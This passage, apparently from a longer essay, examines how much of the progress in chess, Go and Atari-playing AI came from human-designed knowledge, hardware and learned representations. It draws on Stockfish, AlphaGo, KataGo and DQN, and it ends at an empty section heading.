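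The probes did poorly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and their scores for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Many of the failures involved pawns. The network may still have represented these concepts. There are usually more pawns than any other kind of piece, so information about them may be spread over many activations, and the penalty on the probe's weights makes scattered information harder to pick up.

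A successful probe shows that a concept is correlated with the network's activations, but the network may never use that concept to choose a move. It may instead compute something else that usually accompanies the concept. One test would be to change only the concept and see whether the move changes. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult with the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so changing one concept changes another. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but the network might then behave incoherently because the altered activations would be unlike any that occurred in training.

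Some probes, including the one for threats, worked best in the early layers and much worse in the later ones. The network may compute threats early, use them to work out something else and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. In the first case, threats would be a concept the network uses, but the probe results are consistent with both explanations.

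The probe's mistakes also depended on how the two programs search. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, often midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation could ignore this because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. The search that people build around an evaluation function therefore partly determines what the function needs to learn.

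### Hand-designed inputs return

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers to compute which pieces attack which. Stockfish's has only a few, and its first layer adds up a separate contribution from each piece. It is hard to express whether a rook attacks a queen as a sum over single pieces, because the answer depends on where both pieces are and whether anything stands between them.

On 12 November 2025 the developers began to supply this information directly by adding "Threat Inputs" to the existing inputs (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). Each threat input represents a pair of pieces on particular squares and is active when the first piece attacks the second piece's square. The work took more than half a year. Other engines, including Monty and PlentyChess, had adopted similar inputs.

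The new version passed tests at three game lengths, where the results suggest modest gains of about 2, 4 and 7 Elo points, with the largest in the longest games. These figures are probably a little high because such tests stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A separate test on ARM processors, which run most phones, showed a gain of 13.9 points. Stockfish 18, which included the change, beat version 17 by up to 46 points in the developers' tests, but it also had a better search.

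According to a development note from Stockfish (2026), the first layer had become much smaller since the threat inputs were introduced, which made it worthwhile to double the next layer from 16 units to 32. These human-supplied inputs seem to have taken over part of the first layer's work, although the note doesn't include a test of this.

Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, removed redundant threat inputs and added new ones for pairs of pawns. It gained up to 44 points over version 18, though this again includes the effect of other improvements. Threats and pawns had both been headings in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, so the developers are once again telling the program which relationships matter, but training now determines how much each one is worth. A hand-written evaluation needed a score for a rook that attacks a queen, whereas the new input records only that the attack exists.

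This is much closer to what Tesauro did in backgammon. Although the attempt to reuse the old evaluation failed, this suggests that chess knowledge still helps Stockfish, by a few points at a time, if people put it in a form that the network can learn from.

### Separating software from hardware

Stockfish's tests run both versions on the same hardware, so they measure improvements in software but not how much of the long rise in computer chess strength came from faster machines.

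In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to find out. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A program written for today's machines may play poorly on a slow one, and a program from the 1990s may be unable to make much use of a fast one. If so, comparing the two on modern hardware would overstate how much better the new software is in general.

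Christiano's design needs two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the researcher finds how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the researcher finds how much computing power the old program needs to catch up. This measures the same improvement plus adaptation to modern hardware. In Christiano's illustrative example, the new program needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, and the old program needs 10,000 times that of the new hardware. Software would then be 100 times more efficient at the old task, and adaptation would account for a further factor of 100.

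Hippke, who had already published related experiments, took up the challenge. In one comparison, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021 (a compute-equivalent gain of 32). In the reverse test, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less computing power. The two factors are so close that adaptation seems to have mattered little over these eight years, but the reverse test used only ten games.

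A good desktop computer became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 this extra speed raised its rating by 189 points. The two versions were 379 points apart on an independent rating list, so hardware explained about half of the progress. In the Stockfish project's own tests, which match each version against others, the gap was 631 points, which would lower hardware's share to 30%. Because the two results differ so much, it is reasonable to treat the gains in Stockfish's announcements as upper estimates.

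Hippke's other comparison covered about 25 years. Rebel 6, one of the best programs of the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 points below Stockfish's rating of 3,630, at 2,689. Rebel's rating on a Pentium PC in 1996 was 2,415, so about 200 times more computing power added 274 points. That is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel in 1996 and Stockfish 13 on the modern machine, and software accounts for the other 77%.

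The 23% is uncertain because Rebel's old rating and Stockfish's come from different lists with different opponents. If the two scales were 100 points apart, hardware's share could be anywhere from 16% to 28%. Hippke attributed the difference between the eight-year and 25-year results to diminishing returns, since each further doubling of speed adds fewer points.

Another of Hippke's measurements also suggests adaptation. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining only about 20,000 positions a move, compared with Rebel's 16 million. Running Stockfish at its normal speed on the modern machine, almost 900 times faster, raised its rating by the full 941 points. Rebel had gained 274 points from a speedup of about 200 times. The ranges of speed differ, but Stockfish seems to have gained far more from a given increase in speed. If so, hardware's share of the total improvement depends on which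 program is used to measure it, and is small with the old program but larger with the new one.

Earlier and later surveys disagree just as widely about hardware's share of the progress. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware, though she called the estimates very noisy. One source credited hardware with 200 points for each extra move of lookahead between 1978 and 1989, which would mean better software contributed nothing. Grace thought this implausible, partly because Rybka, a later program, improved by about 200 points between versions 1.1 and 4.1 on equivalent hardware.

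Thompson and colleagues give hardware far more credit. They fitted a straight line to the ratings and computing power of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

The 88% is not hardware's share of the progress. Software improved over the same 60 years in which computers became faster, and a line that includes only computing power credits it with any improvement that happened at the same time. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power does cause better play, since programmers have shown this in experiments. That is true, but it doesn't separate the effect of faster computers from that of the better software that ran on them. Running one program at different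 speeds does separate them:

| Evidence | Increase in computing power | Elo gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 31 programs | Tenfold | 242 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team's estimate | Tenfold | 200 | 200 |
| Stockfish 3 at higher speed | 8 times | 189 | About 210 |
| Rebel 6 at higher speed | About 200 times | 274 | About 120 |

Hippke ran two programs at higher speed, and both gained less per tenfold speedup than Thompson and colleagues' line predicts. One would expect this if part of the 242 points came from software, but two programs are too few to say how large that part was.

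Learned evaluation makes the division even harder. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programs had gained from large computers, such as endgame tables and learned heuristics, or at least measure its effect. Counting it as software would overstate the return on human research. He had meant to use a version of Stockfish from before August 2020. Hippke used Stockfish 13, which included the neural network, so the software share in both comparisons includes what the network learned from positions scored by other computers. The number of positions Stockfish examines during a game does not include the computing time spent on that scoring.

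## Go: removing human knowledge step by step

Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation once a network had made it redundant. DeepMind went much further in Go, building a series of programs between 2015 and 2019 that used less and less human knowledge and kept getting stronger. The series is probably the best evidence from games that learning can replace expert knowledge. But DeepMind often changed several parts of a program at once, and some of its own tests suggest that other changes mattered more than removing human knowledge.

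Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A chess program can start by counting pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it, so a good evaluation function is very hard to write by hand.

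Tesauro suspected that simple raw inputs would help much less in Go than in backgammon, and early attempts were consistent with this. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two programs that learned Go through self-play and temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. Both reached only a weak amateur level, even though one of them, NeuroGo, had a network structure based on Go knowledge. Programs with Monte Carlo tree search did better, but they relied on hand-crafted features to choose moves. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years when AlphaGo appeared.

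### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from the online Go server KGS. Self-play then improved it until it won 80% of its games against the original. The value network estimated who would win from a given position and learned from self-play games.

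The search makes many passes through the possible continuations before each move. On each pass, it starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest total of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position and a is a move. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The sum covers every move b from the same position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

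Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average evaluation of 0.30, and move B 15 times, with an average of 0.20. The policy network gave each move a probability of 0.3. U is then 0.3 × 10/81, or about 0.04, for A and 0.3 × 10/16, or about 0.19, for B. Adding U to the average gives 0.34 for A and 0.39 for B, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher average so far.

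When a pass reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last pass, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The policy network keeps the search on plausible moves, and the value network lets the program evaluate a position without playing the game out.

AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate of a position with the result of a rollout, a very fast simulated game from that position to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) describes the rollout rules as a weighted sum of small local patterns. People wrote some of these patterns to express common-sense Go knowledge, and DeepMind fitted the weights to 8 million positions from human games. The rollout rules predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network, but they took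 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

Human knowledge also entered through the input, which consisted of 48 planes, each a 19 × 19 grid that recorded one fact about every point. Some planes recorded the stones and recent moves. Others recorded how many liberties a group had, how many stones a move would capture, or whether a ladder would work. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens to capture on every move, and it can run across the whole board.

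DeepMind measured how much these features helped the policy network to predict human moves. Its accuracy was 57.0% with all of them and 55.7% with only the board and the move history. The features may have mattered more than this 1.3-point difference suggests, because DeepMind also found that small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in playing strength.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

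DeepMind named the early versions after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero followed.

Where available, the table gives Elo ratings from DeepMind's tournament, played at five seconds a move. GPUs are graphics processors, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to that block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

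| Program | Input | Human games | Rollouts | Rules in search | Network | Hardware in play | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 48 planes, many hand-crafted | Yes | Yes | Supplied | Plain, separate | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Hand-crafted features | Yes | Yes | Supplied | Plain, separate, larger | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Same features as Lee | At the start | Yes | Supplied | Residual, joint | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
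| AlphaGo Zero | 17 raw planes | No | No | Supplied | Residual, joint | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | 17 raw planes | No | No | Supplied | Residual, joint | 4 TPUs | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Raw planes | No | No | Learned | Residual, with a learned model of the game | – | Slightly above AlphaZero |

Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against the human players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculations, because programs that play only each other get unrealistically high ratings.

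AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which still used Lee's hand-crafted features and rollouts and was first trained on human games, had already gained 1,119 of those points, or 77%. So most of the improvement came before DeepMind removed this human knowledge.

Master differed from Lee in its network, its search and its training algorithm, all of which it shared with AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero learned through the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero, with 1,600 passes of search for each move. The search usually finds much better moves than the network would choose alone, so copying its choices improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the following quantity:

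l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's actual result, and v is the network's prediction of it. π gives each move a probability based on how often the search tried it, and p gives the network's own probabilities. The last term, scaled by the constant c, keeps the network's weights small.

### Tests of one change at a time

To measure the effect of the network's structure, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Two designs were plain and two were residual. One of each type had separate networks for policy and value, and the other had a single network with two outputs. The residual structure added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

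Together, these gains are about as large as the gap between Lee and Master. The pools of opponents were different, so the figures need not match exactly, but network design could explain most of that gap. The design was human engineering, although little of it was Go knowledge. DeepMind based the network on the best designs for image recognition.

The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of each design choice. The residual networks were also much deeper, with 39 layers in each main part compared with 12. A joint network does one calculation where separate networks do two, so it can search more in the same five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought this mattered less than having to learn a representation useful for both tasks. A match with equal numbers of search passes would have separated the effect of extra search from that of the shared representation. The training games also came from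 a joint residual network, which may have favoured that design.

A second test compared self-play with human data. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's structure to predict the moves in the KGS games. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Tesauro had found the same pattern in backgammon.

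The self-taught network also appears to have predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately. In the paper's table, its mean squared error is 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, although a sentence in the text states the reverse.

The two networks differed in more than the source of their games. The human-trained network learned from about 160,000 amateur games on KGS, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The first network learned to copy the moves people had played, and the second learned to copy the moves chosen by a search that was stronger than the network alone. The test shows that self-play with search beats imitation of this particular collection of games. A network trained on a larger collection of professional games would have been harder to beat.

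The match between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero comes closest to testing the removal of human knowledge. Zero won by 89 games to 11, a lead of about 360 Elo points. But DeepMind had removed the hand-crafted features, the rollouts and the human starting games all at once, so it is unclear which of them made Master weaker. The rollouts may simply have taken time that the search could have used better. Zero's final version also had 40 residual blocks and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, and Silver and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for Master.

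The match is strong evidence that a top Go program no longer needed this knowledge, but weaker evidence for the common interpretation that the knowledge did harm.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Brundage questioned, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, how much of its strength came from better algorithms. DeepMind had published a chart showing AlphaGo far ahead of earlier programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen. The single-machine AlphaGo in that chart ran on 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. Brundage pointed out that with the same CPUs but only one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the earlier programs, and possibly no better than the newest version of Zen.

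AlphaGo's largest configuration ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Changing only the hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 on the smallest configuration to well over 3,000 on the largest, which is the difference between a strong amateur and a professional.

Brundage argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how significant AlphaGo was. AlphaGo had learned from the KGS games, and nobody yet knew how well it would play without them. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had only one or two on its Go program, darkforest. Some of DeepMind's researchers also had long experience of Go and computer Go. Brundage thought this experience had guided their choice of networks and training methods, so it was a human contribution even where the code contained no Go knowledge. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing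 Atari system to Go with the same result.

Brundage's hardware comparison has the problem that Christiano raised for chess. AlphaGo's design depended on GPUs and Crazy Stone used none, so a test on small hardware puts AlphaGo at a disadvantage, while a test on a large cluster might disadvantage Crazy Stone. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Without that test, his figures show only that AlphaGo used extra hardware very well, which could itself be a result of better algorithms.

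AlphaGo Zero showed a year later that strong play didn't require human games. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Hardware during play can't explain that result, because AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Much of the computing had moved into training instead. Without search, the final AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055, almost as high as AlphaGo Fan with search on 176 GPUs. Search added another 2,130 points, but a simple ablation like this is a misleading measure of how much each part contributed, because the network guided the search and had learned its moves from search during training.

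### The price of Go knowledge in computing power

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for self-play, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that it took about 41 TPU-years in total. Wu wanted to reach a similar level with far less computation. His program, KataGo, follows AlphaZero's method and starts from random play without human games, but he added several techniques, some of which use Go knowledge.

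KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's advantage at "several orders of magnitude", which is more than the measurement by KataGo's developer, David Wu, supports.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu trained more versions for about two days each, leaving one technique out of each. He then calculated how much longer each version took than the full one to reach the same strength. This compute-equivalent gain measures human knowledge by the computing power it saves.

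KataGo's network receives some Go knowledge as input. Besides the stones, the recent moves and the rules in force, it receives each group's liberties, the stones that a ladder would capture, and the areas that are safe whatever the opponent does. Wu removed these Go-specific features, together with two small rules that end finished games sooner.

The rest of the Go knowledge was in what the network had to predict. AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions from a single result per game, so after a loss it has to work out which part of the board went wrong. KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each point at the end. For ownership, training reduces this quantity:

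−w Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. ô is the network's prediction, and w sets how much this task counts. A full board gives 361 separate corrections instead of one, and a mistake about one corner mainly affects what the network learns about that corner. KataGo does not use the ownership predictions to choose moves, but learning to make them improves the rest of the network.

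Wu's other four techniques could work in many games. KataGo does a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the rest. The quick searches let it finish more games, which improves its value predictions, and the full searches give the policy better training examples. KataGo also forces the search to try unusual moves, then removes most of these trials from the training data so the network doesn't learn to imitate bad moves. Global pooling gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board. Finally, the network learns to predict the opponent's reply.

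| Technique removed | Type | Elo points lost | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed full and quick searches | General | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced trials with cleaned-up training data | General | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65 times |
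| Go features and rules for ending games | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55 times |

After two days of training without the Go features, KataGo was as strong as the full version was after about 1.3 days. The speedups from the two Go-specific techniques multiply to about 2.6, those from the four general techniques to about 3.6, and all six to 9.1. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that basis Go knowledge accounts for a little over 40% of the measured speedup.

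That share is a rough estimate, because multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques don't interact, and Wu never removed more than one at a time. The product also leaves a factor of about 5.5 between KataGo and ELF unexplained. Wu suspected that his short runs understated the total, because several of the techniques became more useful as training went on. He attributed some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

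KataGo's results are consistent with AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program could become superhuman without hand-crafted Go features, and KataGo showed that such features still saved a good deal of training. DeepMind saw a similar but smaller effect in chess and shogi when it replaced AlphaZero's original output, which arranged possible moves by starting square and direction, with a plain list of moves. The final strength was almost the same, but training was slightly slower.

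A company with thousands of TPUs can absorb a factor of 2.6 in compute, but it mattered much more to Wu. His general techniques were also human engineering, but other developers can reuse them easily. For example, predicting an opponent's reply could help in many games, whereas a ladder detector is useful only in Go.

### What self-play learns late or misses

The ladder inputs supply knowledge that self-play is slow to discover. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences and most of the basic concepts of human Go by itself, much as AlphaZero came to represent many human chess concepts. To their surprise, it learned ladders only much later in training, although human beginners learn about them early. One possible reason is that a ladder can cross the whole board, while each pattern detector in a convolutional network covers only a few neighbouring points.

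Longer training doesn't remove every weakness. By 2022 KataGo's latest networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as Wu's original run, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained to defeat KataGo. The best-known attack leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and misjudge its safety until the group can't be saved, a danger that an ordinary human player can understand.

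Tesauro suggested that a self-taught backgammon network learns to handle the positions that its own style of play produces. The attack on KataGo seems to exploit the corresponding weakness. Self-play seldom produces the rings it relies on, so the network gets little practice in judging them. A high Elo rating against similar programs does not reveal the problem, because those programs rarely create such positions either.

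KataGo had this weakness despite its liberty and ladder inputs, so adding some human knowledge does not guarantee that the network will use it in every position. We also can't infer that the weakness comes from the lack of human games, because a network trained on them would also see few such rings. A competent human opponent would rarely allow one to matter.

### What DeepMind left in

Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, including the grid encoding of the board and the exact rules that the search relied on. The rules also determined how the program encoded special cases, such as castling in chess. The typical number of legal moves set the amount of random exploration, and games ended if they reached a maximum length based on typical games.

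Marcus counted far more human knowledge in AlphaGo Zero, including the tree search and the convolutional layers. He pointed out that most of the people who built it knew Go well, including Fan Hui, who co-wrote the paper. He also said he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent could play as well after a similar amount of training. DeepMind's comparison of four network structures doesn't test this, because all four were convolutional.

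The two lists differ mainly because they answer different questions. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues define domain knowledge as whatever someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same kind. Tree search doesn't count, because it works for chess and shogi as well as Go. Marcus was asking how much of the program's ability came from experience, so for him tree search counts in full, however many games it works for.

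Both ways of counting are reasonable. The first is more useful for predicting how much work the next board game will take, but less useful for tasks unlike board games. As Marcus argued, AlphaZero's success showed that its machinery was enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but not whether it would be enough for anything else.

Marcus was less convincing about symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. Marcus counted the omission of this technique from AlphaZero's chess version as another case of human knowledge entering the system. But Silver and colleagues left it out for all three games, including Go, where it would have helped. They also stopped tuning the search settings separately for each game.

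AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but it had trained on 21 million games, more than four times as many. The extra computing may have made up for the missing knowledge, as KataGo's figures would suggest, so the result doesn't prove that the symmetry trick was worthless.

Marcus also complained that AlphaZero was tied to one board size, whereas a person can switch to a smaller board without learning the game again. KataGo removed this limit. Wu trained a single network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19 and with varying rules. He designed its layers and training games to allow this, so the flexibility came from engineering as well as learning.

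DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, removed a larger item on both lists, the use of exact rules in the search, by learning its own model of the game. One part of the network turns the board into a set of internal numbers. A second part predicts how a possible move would change those numbers. A third part uses the numbers to estimate good moves and the likely winner. The search looks ahead with these numbers and never calculates an actual board position. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board either, since training only rewards it for predicting what the search uses.

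MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, so the search did not need a supplied simulator. It also learned to play Atari video games. Marcus had expected that any program that could play both kinds of game would need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's separate systems had. MuZero partly supports this view, because it combined tree search with an added structure for learning a model. But neither addition was specific to Go or to any one video game, which weakens his further suggestion that each type of task would need its own built-in machinery.

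The rest of Marcus's list still applies to MuZero. People supplied its tree search, its convolutional layers, the grid encoding of the Go board and the game it practised on. MuZero did not use the rules to look ahead, but it still relied on ordinary game code to determine which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won. For Go, that code is easy to write and can run millions of games. For a task with no such simulator, someone would have to build one, or the program would have to learn from far less practice.

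## Atari games: learned vision against simple designed features

MuZero learned both Atari video games and Go, but DeepMind had been working on Atari since before AlphaGo. A Go program receives the board as a grid of stones, while a program that plays Atari from the screen first has to work out which pixels belong to a ball or an alien. Researchers have tried both hand-designed features and features learned by a network for this, on the same games.

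The Atari 2600 is an old home console with 128 bytes of memory, a screen of 160 × 210 pixels in 128 colours, and a joystick that allows 18 actions. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced software that lets programs play the console's games, and tested several agents on more than 55 of them. The games range from shooting to bowling, so a method that does well on most of them must be fairly general.

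### How the deep Q-network learned from pixels

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The researchers started from TD-Gammon, although attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers had gone badly and many in the field thought the approach worked only in backgammon.

DQN's convolutional network takes in recent screens and has one output for each joystick action. The output Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, DQN calculates a target for that estimate:

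y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent earns 1 point by firing, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 2. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. If the network had estimated 2.5 for firing, training raises that estimate.

Successive screens look almost the same, so a network that learns from them in order can become unstable. DQN therefore stores its latest million frames and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. It also makes some moves at random so that it keeps exploring.

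Mnih and colleagues trained DQN separately on seven games, for 10 million frames each, with the same network design and almost the same settings. Its average score was higher than the earlier reinforcement learners' on all seven games and higher than an expert human's on three. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, DQN averaged 168 points, compared with 31 for the human and 6 for the best earlier reinforcement learner. In Q*bert, it averaged 1,952 points, compared with 18,900 for the human.

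The same comparison includes a program that evolved its networks. One version used a hand-engineered object detector, and another used a simpler map of the screen's colours. The detector raised the program's best score in all seven games, from 4 to 52 in Breakout and from −16 to 19 in Pong. DQN's average score was higher than the detector version's best in every game except Space Invaders, but the two programs also differed in how they learned.

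A larger version of DQN followed in 2015. It trained for 200 million frames on each of 49 games and reached at least 75% of a human's score in 29 of them.

### What people still decided

Mnih and colleagues wrote that DQN received no game-specific information or hand-designed visual features. This is mostly fair, but they did prepare the input. They converted each screen to grey, shrank it, and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels that roughly covered the playing area. They also stacked the last four screens, since a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

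The researchers also had DQN choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, which let it play about four times as many games in the same computing time. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink and were off in the frames DQN received. DQN could hardly have found this problem by itself, but the researchers noticed it and switched to every third frame for that game. This was the only setting they changed between games.

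Mnih and colleagues also changed DQN's objective by clipping rewards. Because scores differ enormously between games, they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but it hid the size of each reward. Andelefski and Schiffer explain in *Assisted Feature Engineering and Feature Learning to Build Knowledge-based Agents* that in Space Invaders, a mothership occasionally crosses the top of the screen and is worth a large bonus. With clipping, shooting it earns the same +1 as shooting any other alien.

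The 2015 version had two further aids. It could use only the joystick actions that have a distinct effect in each game, and each training episode ended when the agent lost a life. Ending episodes this way may have taught the agent to avoid dying, which is usually a good strategy.

Most of these choices take a few lines of code and work for dozens of games, so Silver and colleagues would hardly count them as domain knowledge, while Marcus would count them all.

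### Features that imitate the network

A convolutional network has a good deal of built-in structure before it learns anything. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's success came from that structure and how much from the features it learned in each game. They designed fixed features with properties similar to the network's, adding one property at a time, and gave them to a much simpler learner.

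Liang and colleagues began with an existing set of features that divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which of the 128 colours appear in each tile. A program using these features has to learn about a bullet near an alien separately for the left and right of the screen. A convolutional network doesn't, because it applies the same detectors everywhere. So they added features that record whether two colours appear at a given distance from each other anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one.

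Next they added features that capture movement by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier. For example, a feature could record that one colour had been two tiles to the left of another colour's current position. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs and used the blobs' positions, since one blob often corresponds to one object. The full set has about 115 million possible features, although most never occur.

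The learner estimates the value of an action with a weighted sum of these features, θᵀφ(s, a), just as Stockfish once evaluated chess positions. It adjusts the weights θ by an error much like TD-Gammon's:

δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, while DQN uses the action with the highest estimate. If δ is positive, the weights of the features that were recently present go up. In Pong, the agent could learn that moving up is good when the ball's colour is above the bat's. The program can't combine features into new ones, so all its visual features come from the designers.

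Average scores over 24 training runs show what each addition did:

| Game | Relative positions | With movement | With movement and blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 34.9 | 207.7 | 257.0 |
| Q*bert | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
| Asterix | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |

Movement features helped in 40 of the 49 games that the 2015 DQN had played. Blob features were less reliable, and in Asterix they halved the score, perhaps because the program merged objects that it needed to tell apart.

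Liang and colleagues compared the full set of features with the 2015 DQN. Their median run beat DQN's score in 21 of the 49 games, and in three others the difference was not statistically significant. Their best run won in 32. A randomly chosen run on a randomly chosen game had a 41% chance of beating DQN, compared with about 50% if the two methods were equally good. They concluded that the fixed features were competitive but probably slightly worse. The features also needed much less computation. On the same kind of processor, their program made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, while DQN made about five.

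### Who gets the credit for DQN's gains

Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN's improvement over earlier programs owed less to learned representations than it had seemed. Much of it seems to have come from sensitivity to relative position, movement and small shapes, which the network's designers had built in or made easy to learn. In Pong, Liang and colleagues' fixed features closed the whole gap between the best earlier features and the 2013 DQN. In Breakout they closed about a quarter of it, even with 20 times as many training frames as DQN had. DQN seemed to do best in shooting games and in games where the player needs to see the screen as a whole, which is hard to capture with features for pairs of objects.

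Liang and colleagues designed their features after DQN had succeeded, taking the ideas from its network. If people can write down a good representation only after a learning system has shown what works, the learning deserves some credit for the discovery.

The features also depend on how Atari games look, a complaint Mnih and colleagues had already made about earlier designed features. Many games draw each type of object in its own colour, so a program that treats every colour separately gets a crude object detector without having to learn one. DQN received grey images and had to learn to find objects. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that objects in natural images seldom form a single blob, so their features would be much less useful for camera images.

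Later systems far outperformed DQN, and those described below all kept learned vision. Liang and colleagues thought that better object detection and features for the whole screen might improve their results further, but someone would have had to invent each of these. A network, by contrast, could improve when researchers changed only how it learned.

### How the test affects the score

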